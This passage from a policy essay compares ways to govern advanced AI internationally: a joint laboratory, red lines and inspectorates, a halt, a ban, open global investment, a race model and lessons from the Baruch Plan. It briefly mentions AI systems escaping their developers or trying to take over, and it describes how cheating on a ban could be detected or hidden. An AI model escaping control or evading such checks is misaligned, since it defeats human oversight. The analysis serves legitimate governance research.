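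Supporters could reply that a modest laboratory can grow into something bigger when politics allows. One company leader, Demis Hassabis, has said he would like to see that. At Davos in January 2026, a Bloomberg interviewer asked him whether he would support a pause if every other company agreed to one. He answered "I think so", according to *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026), a blog post that quotes Robert Wright's newsletter. Hassabis said he had always dreamed of scientific collaboration as AGI came close, and sometimes talked of an international equivalent of CERN, where the best minds would take the "final steps" together with philosophers, social scientists and economists. He added that a pause needed the whole world to agree on at least minimum standards, and that international co-operation was "a little bit tricky at the moment".

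Wright pointed out that this was an easy promise to make, because nobody expected the other companies to agree. The promise also concerns something larger than a laboratory beside the companies, since the companies would have to bring their most advanced work into it. Starting with a modest laboratory could make that easier, because by the time the companies were willing, it might have secure data centres, trained staff and some experience handling their models. Neither RAISE nor EFAI has these yet. Stellar Moments' *Hassabis on an AI Shift Bigger Than the Industrial Age* (2026) reports that in the same interview Hassabis put the chance of AGI by 2030 at 50%.

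## The case against a joint laboratory: agree on limits first, or leave the building to companies

Some critics of a joint laboratory think nobody should build the most advanced AI yet. They want states to put their scarce diplomatic effort into limits and inspection. Others think companies should keep building it under government rules, while people around the world buy shares in those companies. The two groups disagree with each other at least as much as with the laboratory's supporters.

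### Inspectors before laboratories

The argument for creating an inspectorate before a research organisation relies on two premises: that AI could cause a catastrophe within months or years, and that the main obstacles to safety are weak enforcement and a lack of political will, much more than a shortage of research. If both are right, a new research organisation would arrive too late and work on the wrong problem.

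People who argue this way object to each of the main things that a "CERN for AI" could be:

- A new laboratory that built its own models would probably stay two or three generations behind the companies unless they paused.
- A centre for safety research would have no power over the companies, so it would not change their incentives.
- A merger of the leading companies into one project, combined with a pause, would make the world safer, but it is very unlikely to happen.

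On this view, governments might agree to the versions of the organisation that would do little for safety, but not to the one that would help. But the objection to a research centre goes too far, because inspectors would need the tests such a centre could develop.

The alternative is to start with red lines, meaning binding limits on what AI anyone may build and what they may use it for. States would then create an agency like the IAEA to check that everyone respects them. Red lines already have some support. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, leading companies promised to define the point at which severe risks from a model would become intolerable. China's premier, Li Qiang, has said that AI development needs a red line that nobody may cross. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, an international appeal, does not ask for an inspectorate, which its drafters considered but left out mostly because they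 thought it sounded too technical to attract wide support.

Supporters of this order also cite precedents. In the Vienna Convention of 1985, states agreed to protect the ozone layer but set no binding limits on the chemicals that damage it. The Montreal Protocol added limits two years later, and states tightened them as experts reported on the science. The EU passed its AI Act before it had settled every technical threshold, and left its AI Office to work out the rest with outside experts.

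These precedents are a good reason not to wait until every detail is ready. They are weaker evidence on whether limits should come before institutions. The Vienna Convention contained no red line, and the IAEA opened in 1957, eleven years before states signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which it now helps to enforce. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which created its own inspectorate, is a closer match. The ozone problem was also easier to solve, because a few firms made most of the chemicals and could soon sell substitutes. Narrow AI systems might provide some of the benefits of superintelligence, but probably not its military advantages.

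At least one advocate of an inspectorate would support a joint project if it came with a pause and united Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI in one organisation, but doesn't expect this to happen because the companies' leaders have too much ego to give up control. Even Mistral, which is well behind them, would probably resist.

### An off switch, and three alternatives to it

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) makes the most systematic case for agreeing on limits first. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that expects superintelligence to cause human extinction if anyone builds it soon. They compare four ways governments might respond to advanced AI and rate the risks of each, including "lock-in", in which the world gets stuck with something harmful, such as a permanent global dictatorship.

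| Scenario | Loss of control over AI | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch, then a halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light regulation of companies | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Mutual threats of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

An off switch is the legal, technical and institutional means to stop dangerous AI work everywhere. States could build one without agreeing on how dangerous AI is or committing to use it. Barnett and Scher think this makes an off switch easier to accept than an immediate ban, since even a government that worries only about terrorists would want to be able to shut down a dangerous system.

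They hope that states will eventually use the switch to halt frontier AI. A halt might begin with an emergency, such as an AI system that escapes from its developer. A pause of months or years would follow, and then a moratorium that could last for decades. If American companies were far enough ahead, the United States could pause alone at first and use the time to negotiate. That would be a sacrifice, so other governments would have reason to believe the United States took the danger seriously. If the lead was small, China would have to pause at the same time.

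Barnett and Scher reject a US national project because so much would have to go right. The United States would need to keep its lead, prevent theft, avoid a war, keep control of its AI, turn the AI into a decisive advantage and stop anyone from using it to seize power at home. If each of these had an independent 80% chance of success, all six would happen only about a quarter of the time. But a halt would also need many things to go right, because states would have to agree to it, locate the chips, keep the agreement going through changes of government and recognise when it was safe to end it.

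They expect light regulation to be unstable, because governments will want more control once AI matters to their national security. In the meantime companies would race, and foreign states would steal their models. Under mutual threats of sabotage, each great power would disrupt any rival project that seemed close to a decisive advantage. This deterrence works only if each project's security is good enough to keep terrorists out but poor enough for rival states to see inside. A government that improved its project's security would upset the balance, and an actual attack could start a war.

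The ratings are Barnett and Scher's own judgements, and those for the halt largely assume that states can make it work. They list "difficult to implement" as a drawback, but the risk ratings don't reflect it. They also concede that past bans mostly covered technologies with modest short-term benefits, whereas AI will be extremely useful up to the point where progress has to stop. The medium rating for lock-in reflects the risk that whoever controls the world's chips to enforce a halt will abuse that power.

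None of the four scenarios is a joint laboratory, so comparing them doesn't show that a halt would be better than one. Barnett and Scher call a halt "not a complete strategy" and mostly leave the question of how it would end for later. They suggest it might end with a single international project, like CERN, that develops advanced AI slowly and cautiously. They therefore disagree with supporters of a joint laboratory partly about when to build one.

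Barnett, Scher and two colleagues later drafted a treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They believe the treaty would be technically sufficient if states put it into effect today, though advances in AI could weaken it. They acknowledge that the political will does not yet exist.

### Miotti's case for prohibition

In 2023 Andrea Miotti proposed a ban on building AI above a set limit, with an exemption for a single laboratory. *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (Miotti, 2026) drops the laboratory and argues only for prohibition.

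The argument begins with how little anyone understands about AI models. Dario Amodei has estimated that people understand perhaps 3% of what happens inside them. Miotti concludes that no technical solution is in sight for controlling AI much more capable than people. Even if a scientist or a joint laboratory found one, nothing would stop another company or country from rushing ahead without it.

Miotti thinks governments could enforce a ban because few firms make advanced chips and large data centres are visible from space. The Federation of American Scientists used free satellite images to follow the construction of a large data centre in the United Arab Emirates from 2024 to 2025. As in the 2023 plan, the United States would start with a ban at home and then form a coalition. The coalition would use export controls, sanctions and intelligence against anyone outside it who tried to build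 superintelligence.

But this opportunity may not last. Miotti warns that within a few years, better algorithms and chips could make the resources needed for superintelligence too small to monitor. A longer ban would probably also have to restrict research on algorithms. That research is harder to observe, and restricting it would be much more intrusive.

Some people think a treaty is politically impossible. Miotti replies that people once said the same about limiting the spread of nuclear weapons, and that nobody has used one in a conflict since 1945. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because nine countries have nuclear weapons and the world has depended on them not using them in war since then. If Miotti is right that nobody could control a superintelligence, the ban would have to stop even the first country from building one.

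Support for prohibition is broader than in 2023. Signatories of a 2025 statement include Susan Rice, a former national security adviser to President Obama, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump. Another signatory, the former UK defence secretary Des Browne, writes in RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late* that Britain should ban superintelligence at home first and then recruit other states. Google DeepMind is based in London, so a British ban would affect at least one leading developer, though the company could move the work abroad.

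By September 2026 legislators had introduced bills in Britain and the United States to ban superintelligence, as Perrigo (2026) reported in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*. Later that month Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, urged governments not to wait for another warning.

The 2025 statement called for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it. According to the Marketing AI Institute, Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, thinks this wording leads to a global body that builds the technology the signatories want to prohibit. Governments already have armies and police, and such a body would also give a group of them sole control of the most powerful technology ever made. Ball calls this "the worst possible way to build superintelligence", although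 he doesn't consider the current race between companies ideal either. The objection applies to a joint laboratory as much as to a ban, and it leads some people to prefer private companies.

### Open global investment

Nick Bostrom's "open global investment" is the most developed plan for leaving AI to companies. In a preamble to a later version, Bostrom describes it as "basically the status quo", or more exactly a model that the status quo already partly resembles. He doesn't hold it with great conviction, but wanted to develop it so that people could compare it with more radical plans. It has five parts:

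- People, companies and governments around the world can buy shares in the companies that develop AGI. Rival powers such as China could invest too, perhaps up to 20% for any one country.
- The host government, probably that of the United States, makes it hard for itself to seize the companies. It could promise not to nationalise them, and the companies could put some of their data centres abroad.
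- The companies strengthen their internal governance. Their boards might meet more often and have their own resources for checking what managers do, and charities that work for all of humanity might own some of the shares.
- Governments set the safety rules. The host government could block a dangerous product or stop development until a company met its standards.
- Countries add international agreements wherever these are desirable and feasible.

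A company can separate the right to profits from the right to vote. In Bostrom's illustrative example, ordinary class A shares have one vote each, class B shares have ten and class C shares have 1,000. If a company issued 900 million class A shares and one million class C shares, the class C owners would hold about 0.1% of the company but nearly 53% of the votes. Bostrom says that votes, like ownership, should ideally be spread widely. But he would let key parties have class C shares as founders, so a company could have millions of foreign shareholders with almost no say.

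Protection against seizure relies mainly on self-interest. If influential people in many countries own shares, they have a personal reason to oppose any government that tries to take those shares. Bostrom compares this with multinational companies that bring in prominent local families as co-investors when they build in countries with unreliable courts. As a technical safeguard, data centres might also run only while enough countries kept sending them signed digital messages. Two-thirds of those countries, for example, could then together shut the centres down if the United States broke its promises.

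Bostrom takes no position on whether there should be one such company or several. Having several would be close to today's arrangement. If there were only one, governments would help it get ahead, for instance by letting it buy its competitors or by restricting their access to chips. As with MacAskill's coalition, a single leader would have more freedom to pause, but there would be a danger of concentrated power.

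### How it compares with a joint laboratory

Bostrom thinks the model's main advantage over a joint laboratory is that it is feasible. AI companies and their investors would rather sell shares than lose their business to an international body. Private investors would provide most of the money. The companies could also rely on property and corporate law that courts have long tested, while a treaty organisation would need new rules untested under pressure.

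Algon (2025), in *Open Global Investment*, compares the models on these and other points, using Bostrom's opinions where possible and filling in the rest:

| | Open global investment, several companies | CERN for AGI | Intelsat for AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would existing companies accept it? | Medium to high | Low | Low |
| Time to set up | Months | Years | Years |
| Needs massive government funding? | No | Yes | Yes |
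| Concentration of power | Very low | High | Medium |
| Ability to enforce safety standards inside the project | Medium | Medium to high | Medium to high |
| Who controls it | Host government and company leaders | The UN or all governments | Participating governments |

A joint laboratory does better on internal safety standards, which is the main reason for wanting one. The estimate of "months" also seems optimistic for the full model, because although a company can list its shares in that time, laws and treaties to protect foreign investors from the American government would probably take much longer.

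Bostrom measures fairness with the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone has the same and close to 1 when one person has everything. He estimates that it is about 0.90 to 0.92 for share ownership worldwide. If Americans, who make up 4.2% of the world's population, shared a national AI project equally and everyone else got nothing, the coefficient would be 1 minus 0.042, or about 0.96. By this measure, share ownership is very unequal but still slightly fairer than a US national project.

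The same calculation is less favourable when the alternative is a joint laboratory. The nine founding countries in MacAskill's coalition have a little over 9% of the world's people. If they divided everything equally among their citizens, the coefficient would be about 0.91, roughly the same as for shares. A worldwide laboratory that gave everyone an equal part would score 0. Ownership of AI companies may also be more unequal than ownership of shares in general, because founders and early investors hold so much. Taxes on the companies' profits would reduce the inequality, but most of that money would go to the host country.

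Bostrom accepts that a project run by the United Nations could be more inclusive, but he doubts that the countries and companies with power today would agree to it, or that it could move quickly enough. These doubts explain why his model is so far from the common good principle he stated in 2014. He still favours humanity working together for the common good when there is an opportunity, but thinks it prudent to develop "second-best options" in case there is none. He intends the model mainly for the period before full superintelligence, after which people may need to rethink governance altogether.

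### What Bostrom's critics say

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI risk, declined to invest in Anthropic at a valuation of about $1 billion to avoid contributing to the danger. Dai objects that Bostrom's model would give an enormous windfall to founders and early investors who, in Dai's view, made extinction more likely. Bostrom replies that these people acted under the existing rules and that there should be a presumption against taking their property afterwards. Governments could still tax them more heavily, perhaps with an extra 10% on incomes above a trillion dollars. This would recover some of the windfall but wouldn't discourage future investors very much.

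Other readers doubted that foreigners would trust the American government to keep its promises. Bostrom points out that foreign investors still buy a lot of American debt, which suggests they trust its financial commitments even if they trust its diplomacy less. But the government has a much stronger motive to seize a company with decisive military technology than to default on its bonds. A country that invested in the company instead of developing its own AI would be risking its security as well as its money.

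One critic argued that shareholders would push a company to put speed before safety, and that the arrangement would be hard to change later. Bostrom calls it a transitional model, but the most valuable company in history would have the power to keep the arrangement in place and a strong reason to do so. In reply to related worries, he says that a dangerous project would need the approval of both the company and the host government, so either could veto it. A government project would have only one veto. But the company and the government might not be very independent, and the more closely they work together, the less each can check the other. Bostrom himself expects AI to move too fast for ordinary regulation and suggests that officials may have to work inside the company, perhaps in a public-private partnership.

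The sharpest disagreement is with people who want to stop AGI development. When a reader complained that Bostrom's model did nothing about an AI that tried to take over the world, Bostrom answered that every model of governance had this problem. A member of the MIRI team behind the four scenarios replied that a halt does address it, because nobody would build such an AI. Bostrom agrees that his model doesn't suit anyone who wants to stop AGI completely, but he thinks developers are more likely to make AI safe than governments are to shut it down.

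He also doubts that stopping would be good for people alive today. Suppose someone would live 40 more years without AGI, and that AGI would arrive in five years and either kill everyone at once or let them live another 1,000 years. Building it would raise this person's life expectancy if the chance of success were above 3.5%, since 3.5% of 1,000 years equals the 35 years at risk. These numbers are invented, but Bostrom makes the same point without them. His critic would refuse the gamble even at 99 to 1 odds of success, because extinction would also end everything that future generations might have had, and because most people never agreed to the risk. Someone who accepts the critic's view will find it hard to support any project that builds superintelligence soon, whether companies or states run it.

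### Slower companies, or several institutions

A July 2026 proposal by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and others, reported in Axios' *First look* (2026), combines parts of both positions. The United States and China would agree on a "verified slowdown", in which several companies in several countries would continue towards superintelligence, but slowly and safely. The companies would disclose everything except their model weights, so that outsiders could check their work. This would deal directly with the race, unlike open global investment with several companies. But it would need much of the inspection that a ban needs, and inspectors may find it harder to tell slow progress from fast progress than to check that a data centre has stopped.

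Others object to the search for one solution. *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* favours a "regime complex", a set of overlapping institutions with no single authority above them. Climate policy is divided this way among treaties, scientific panels, development banks and groups of cities. For AI, separate bodies could assess the science, set standards, share the benefits and deal with threats to security. If one institution failed, the rest would keep working, and countries that disagreed about military AI could still co-operate on giving poor countries access to AI.

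Under this approach no one is in charge, so the institutions may duplicate some work and leave other problems unaddressed. Governments can also pick whichever body suits them or set up a rival one, and the United States and China are especially likely to do so. *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex* treats cyberspace as a warning of how far such fragmentation can go.

Overlapping institutions therefore seem to suit some jobs better than others. If two bodies help a country train its officials, the worst result is some wasted money. But a single gap in a limit on dangerous training runs could defeat the whole effort, because a developer could move to wherever the rules were weakest. A joint laboratory could be one institution among several if it did safety research or provided access to AI. An exclusive laboratory would need much more authority than this approach gives any single body.

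### How supporters of a joint laboratory reply

Supporters can accept that limits should come first and still want to plan the laboratory now. A halt has to end, whether because researchers have made AI safe or because the agreement has broken down. If no joint project is ready by then, companies and national programmes will restart development instead. Secure buildings, trained staff and agreed voting rules would take years to put in place, so states that wait for the halt before planning may start too late.

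The Montreal Protocol also supports the argument that states will accept a ban more readily if they get a share of the benefits. In 1990 its members created a fund to help poorer countries replace the banned chemicals, which gave those countries a reason to join.

A halt would also leave many skilled AI researchers without their usual work. Barnett and Scher ask how governments could keep them away from dangerous projects, and mention US efforts to discourage former Soviet scientists from working on nuclear weapons. Some of those efforts went through an intergovernmental centre in Moscow that paid weapons scientists to do civilian research. A joint laboratory could employ AI researchers in a similar way, but this would also keep their dangerous skills up to date.

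Supporters of a joint laboratory can object that open global investment would not end a race. Several companies would still compete, and Bostrom's single company would need the same suppression of rivals as an exclusive laboratory. They can also argue that China might be more willing to close its own programmes for a project it helped to govern than for an American company in which it owned shares, which Bostrom accepts is possible. He also grants that a collaboration between governments might seem more legitimate, and that other countries might prefer one because its profits would not be subject to American tax. But he thinks it very unlikely that the United States and China would both give up their own projects, and that if they became willing to, they might accept his single company as well.

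People with no savings are a problem for his model too. Bostrom suggests that governments and charities could buy shares for them, and that ideally a fund controlled by the UN might own some. That fund would need members, money, voting rules and a way to divide its income, so states would have to settle many of the same questions as for a joint laboratory.

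## Would states join, and would the race end?

Unless the United States and China both gave up their own AI projects, a joint laboratory would enter the race instead of ending it. How much that matters depends on how many competitors remain and how badly each wants to stop the others from winning. A small mathematical model shows how these two factors combine.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

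A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works and 0 if anyone's AI causes a disaster. If a rival's AI works, the team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. The team doesn't mind who wins when e is 0, and a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster when e is 1.

In the simplest version, no team knows its own capability or any other team's. Suppose every team has chosen the same safety level s, and one team considers cutting its own by a tiny amount ε. The cut changes the result only if the team would otherwise have finished less than ε behind its best rival. Capabilities are spread evenly over a range of length μ, so the chance of that is ε/μ. Winning is worth s to the team and losing is worth s(1 − e), a difference of se. The expected gain from the cut is therefore ε × se/μ.

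The cut also has a cost. The team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and if it wins, its AI is now more likely by ε to cause a disaster. The expected cost is ε/n. Teams will keep cutting safety while the gain is larger than the cost and will raise it when the cost is larger, so they settle where the two are equal, at se/μ = 1/n. Safety cannot go above 1, which gives:

s = min(1, μ/(ne))

A large μ means that skill matters much more than risk-taking, so skimping on safety gains a team little. With μ = 1, everything depends on the number of teams multiplied by their enmity:

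| Teams | n | e | Safety (s) | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five separate teams | 5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 50% |
| Two of the five merge, and enmity rises a little | 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% |
| Two blocs, no more hostile than before | 2 | 0.4 | 1 | 0% |
| Two blocs, twice as hostile | 2 | 0.8 | 0.625 | 37.5% |
| Two blocs, as hostile as the model allows | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 50% |
| Five separate teams, half as hostile | 5 | 0.2 | 1 | 0% |

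Merging always helps if enmity stays the same or falls. If enmity rises, merging helps only if the number of teams multiplied by enmity still falls. If five teams become two, enmity can rise a lot before merging stops helping, but if only two teams merge, it can rise very little. This is a problem for an American-led coalition that absorbs a few allied projects and frightens China.

The last row weakens the general case for a joint laboratory. Five separate teams that became half as hostile would be as safe as two friendly blocs, without merging. Armstrong and colleagues list joint projects as one way to reduce enmity, along with building trust, sharing discoveries and agreeing on common aims. A credible promise to share the winnings might reduce enmity as much as a joint laboratory would.

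Nobody can measure enmity on the model's scale, so the percentages are not forecasts. The model also leaves out much of what a treaty would do, because teams choose their safety level once and can't negotiate, inspect one another or agree to stop. In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought it fairly realistic that teams would not know their own capabilities, since nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. Companies today know much more about where they stand, and the paper's results for better-informed teams matter mainly for secrecy.

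In the model, every team has the same enmity towards every other, although an American company may mind losing to China far more than losing to another American company. Every team's capability also comes from the same range, so a merged team is no stronger than the teams that formed it. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that the model also treats a disaster as equally bad for everyone. A developer whose mistakes would mostly hurt other people has less reason to be careful.

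Perhaps the most generous assumption is that any team can achieve complete safety (s = 1) by going slowly enough. Under this assumption, a laboratory without rivals would choose s = 1 and never have an accident. In reality, ending the race would only give researchers more time to learn how to make a superintelligence safe.

### Whether fear of a disaster could stop the race

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that even a great danger may not make governments slow down without a treaty, if second place is worth little and a catastrophe would hit everyone. Suppose two governments each have an AI system that carries a 10% risk of catastrophe, and each expects the other to use its system soon. A government that holds back still faces the 10% risk from its rival's system, and if it goes first, it faces a 10% risk from its own. Since the risk is the same either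 way, only the prize for being first affects the decision, however terrible the catastrophe would be.

The argument depends on each government believing that the other will go ahead regardless. People who favour racing tend to see a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that they overestimate the prize and underestimate the risks, and that racing makes the opponent more likely to race too. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues use a mathematical model in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) to argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

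If they are right, the situation may be closer to what game theorists call an assurance game, in which each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does, but races if it expects the other to. For a treaty to work, governments would then mostly need a reliable way to see that the other side is holding back. That wouldn't be enough in a prisoner's dilemma, because a government that can see its rival holding back has an even better opportunity to win. That government would also need to fear punishment, and nobody can easily punish the United States or China.

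A leader faces an assurance game if they believe AI is dangerous, and a prisoner's dilemma if they believe it is simply very useful. Leaders with these different beliefs could be negotiating with each other.

### The Baruch Plan

The United States once offered to hand a decisive military technology to an international body. In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) study that episode for lessons about technologies such as AI.

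In December 1945, four months after atomic bombs destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki, Stalin agreed to create a United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. The US government then asked a committee under Dean Acheson, a senior diplomat, and David Lilienthal, who had run a large public power company, to work out what to propose there. The physicist Robert Oppenheimer led their expert consultants. They finished their report in March 1946.

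They thought inspection would not be enough, because a country could build a plant for peaceful purposes and later use it to make bombs. According to an IAEA history, they therefore wanted no country to keep a plant that could easily switch to weapons production. A new Atomic Development Authority would own the world's uranium mines, refineries and other dangerous facilities. It would run its own reactors and research centres and study both peaceful and military uses of atomic energy. Countries could still have power stations, using fuel that the authority had "denatured" to prevent its use in bombs. Experts at the time wrongly thought this was possible.

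The authority would have been much like an exclusive laboratory for AI. In case it collapsed, Acheson and Lilienthal's group proposed spreading its plants across several countries, so that no state could seize them all and each would have some protection if the others broke the agreement.

The United States would have kept making bombs until the authority existed, then handed over its bombs and factories in phases. American officials had already argued about the order of steps. In November 1945, Vannevar Bush, the government's chief wartime science administrator, proposed sharing basic science first, then introducing inspections, and finally converting American bombs to peaceful uses. A State Department version the next month allowed one stage to begin before the previous one was complete.

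Bernard Baruch, a financier whom the government had appointed to represent it on the commission, presented the official plan on 14 June 1946. He had made it harsher and friendlier to business. Private companies would keep the mines and refineries. Violators would face "immediate, swift, and sure punishment", possibly including atomic attack, and no permanent member of the Security Council could veto the punishment. The process would begin with a survey of Soviet resources, so the Soviet Union would reveal its secrets before the United States had given up anything. The Americans could then withdraw and lose little. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto".

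Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a plan that reversed the order. States would ban atomic weapons and destroy all existing ones within three months of the treaty taking effect. Only the United States had any. Two committees under the Security Council would organise the exchange of information and see that states kept the agreement. Each country would punish its own violators, and the Security Council veto would stay.

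Negotiators spent much of their time arguing about the veto, but Zaidi and Dafoe think the veto probably had little strategic value. Whatever the voting rules, the only real sanction against a great power that broke the treaty would have been the threat of war. The order of the stages was a more serious obstacle. According to a history published by OSTI, the US energy department's office for scientific information, American officials disagreed among themselves about the veto but never considered giving way on the authority or the stages. With the American army demobilising quickly, they saw the bomb as their protection against Soviet troops in Europe.

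The Soviet position shifted a little that autumn. In October Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, a scientific adviser to its delegation, warned Moscow that it looked weak because it seemed to oppose all verification. In November Stalin approved a proposal for permanent control with special inspection bodies. But he had started a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* cautions that his interest in the talks doesn't mean he wanted them to succeed. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb.

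Baruch was inflexible too. Time reported that he treated the slightest suggestion of change as an outrage, and that most of the commission's twelve members eventually opposed his demand for an immediate vote. He then made his first concession. The commission voted on 30 December 1946, according to a New York Herald Tribune article in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*. Ten members voted for the report containing his plan, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The report then went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto, and the plan got no further.

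Neither country had slowed its weapons programme during the talks. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949. The superpowers had fewer than 20 nuclear weapons in 1947 and more than 10,000 by 1959.

### Which lessons carry over

It is encouraging that the United States, then the only state with the atomic bomb, officially proposed giving it up less than a year after the world learned that it existed. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that governments may seriously consider radical plans when a technology is spectacularly disruptive and ordinary politics seems to have failed. But this support can be shallow and short-lived. By the middle of 1946, the US administration had lost whatever hope it had in international control, and both it and the Soviet Union were negotiating largely for propaganda.

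The dispute over the order of steps would probably return in talks about AI. The United States leads, so it has the most to hand over. China would worry that the Americans would keep their lead after it had declared its data centres, while the Americans would worry about opening their laboratories to Chinese scientists before anyone had counted China's chips. Small steps that both sides take on the same day would be safer than a long sequence in which one side makes all its concessions first.

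The 1946 dispute also shows the limits of voting rules. ControlAI's *Cold War to Code War* attributes the plan's failure to countries' reluctance to give up sovereignty. That is part of it, but the Soviet Union was also being asked to remain without a bomb while its main rival kept some for an unspecified time. A better voting system would not have fixed that. Soviet delegates did have a reasonable complaint about votes. According to a parliamentary paper at the National Library of New Zealand, they expected the United States to dominate the authority through a reliable majority.

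Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) suggests that partial, targeted enforcement may be much more feasible than a powerful monopoly. The history partly supports this. States agreed to create the IAEA, which was far weaker than the authority Baruch proposed, but three countries had the bomb by the time it opened. Partial measures can slow the spread of a technology that several states already have and can live with. They would come too late, however, if the first superintelligence were itself the danger.

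Other differences make AI harder to control. Governments owned nuclear technology in its early decades, while companies build AI and sell it throughout the economy. Everyone had seen what the bomb could do before negotiations started. A country gains little from more nuclear weapons once it can reliably retaliate, but there is no obvious level at which more capable AI would stop being useful. A leader in AI might therefore be giving up more than the United States was in 1946.

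Zaidi and Dafoe also warn against drawing strong conclusions from the plan's failure. It is a single case, and so many things were going wrong between the two countries that the plan would probably have failed even with a better negotiator and a better text.

### Who would have to join, and what they would gain

To end the race at the frontier, a joint laboratory would need the United States and China, the leading companies in both (including DeepSeek and Alibaba in China), and the countries in the chip supply chain. Most of the world's 190 or so states could join later without making the race much worse, although they would have good reasons to want a say.

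The two leading countries would not find the bargain equally attractive. In an invented example, winning the race is worth 100 to a country, coming second is worth 40 and a disaster is worth 0. A joint laboratory is worth 70 to each country if it avoids disaster, but it has a 10% chance of disaster, so joining is worth 63 on average. The follower has a 30% chance of winning the race and a 70% chance of coming second if racing is perfectly safe. Even then, racing is worth only 58 to it on average, so it should join.

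The leader has a 70% chance of winning, and could expect 70 + 12 = 82 from a perfectly safe race. Joining is worth 63, so it should join only if the race has more than a 23% chance of ending in disaster. A more confident leader would join only if the risk were higher. If it thinks it has a 90% chance of winning, the threshold rises to about 33%.

Supporters can try to change the leader's calculation by offering it a larger share, as MacAskill does with 52% of the votes, or by persuading it that its lead won't last. In September 1944 Bush and a colleague, James Conant, told the US government that other countries could catch up within four years, which was one reason they wanted to share scientific information. The first Soviet atomic test came four years after the first American one. The gap between American and Chinese AI models is much shorter, but American leaders may believe that a self-improving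 AI would suddenly make their lead permanent.

The leading state would also have less reason to fear a pre-emptive attack and more freedom to pause. But these benefits matter only to a government that already thinks advanced AI could be dangerous or decisive.

Follower states would probably join, because they would gain access, influence and some protection, but only those that supply chips would have much bargaining power. The companies' managers and investors, however, would lose a great deal if a treaty organisation took over their most valuable work, so a government would have to pay them, compel them or give them a role in the project. The United States did not have this problem when it offered to hand over its atomic factories in 1946, because the government already owned them.

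### Checking that nobody is cheating

States would give up their own projects only if they could detect a secret rival project early enough to respond.

Chips are the best place to start. Inspectors could count them as they leave the factories, and the total should match the number in members' declared data centres. If 50,000 were missing, inspectors would know to look for a hidden site.

States could detect large AI data centres by their electricity use. An H100 chip uses about 1.4 kilowatts once cooling and networking are included, so a site with 100,000 of them needs roughly 140 megawatts, as much as more than 100,000 American homes. A satellite could see the power lines, transformers and extensive cooling equipment such a site would need. A site with 1,000 chips needs 1.4 megawatts, about as much as a large office building, and would be very hard to find this way. The method therefore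 works only as long as dangerous AI needs enormous data centres.

Inspectors would also have to tell whether the chips in a declared data centre were training a forbidden model or serving customers. Training usually needs fast connections among thousands of chips, so members could limit those connections or monitor the traffic on them. They could also require developers to save copies of a model at intervals during training. Inspectors could then repeat a few short stretches of the training on their own chips and check that the results matched. This would show whether the developer had recorded that training run accurately, but not whether it had left another run out of its records.

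Closer inspections reveal more of a company's or an army's secrets. Nuclear inspectors face a similar problem, but it is worse for AI because civilian and military systems can run in the same building on the same chips. A government might accept a satellite overhead but refuse to let a rival's engineer see the weights of its best model.

A joint laboratory could make violations easier to identify than inspections alone would. Acheson and Lilienthal's group wanted one authority to own all the dangerous nuclear plants, partly because a refinery owned by anyone else would then be a violation, whatever its stated purpose. Similarly, if a joint laboratory owned all the very large data centres, inspectors could treat any other as a violation without checking what was running on it. But companies use equally large data centres to serve their customers, so states would have to move much of the world's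 ordinary AI business into the laboratory's.

Members would have to depend on whistle-blowers and their own intelligence services to detect secret work on algorithms, as they do with other weapons.

### What governments have done so far

The closest thing to a new intergovernmental organisation for AI is the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed in July 2025. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). They included Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Laos. At the end of the month, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs announced another signing, with representatives of Brunei, Iran, Sudan, Togo and Vietnam (*Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign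 Representatives*, 2026). By August, 38 countries had signed.

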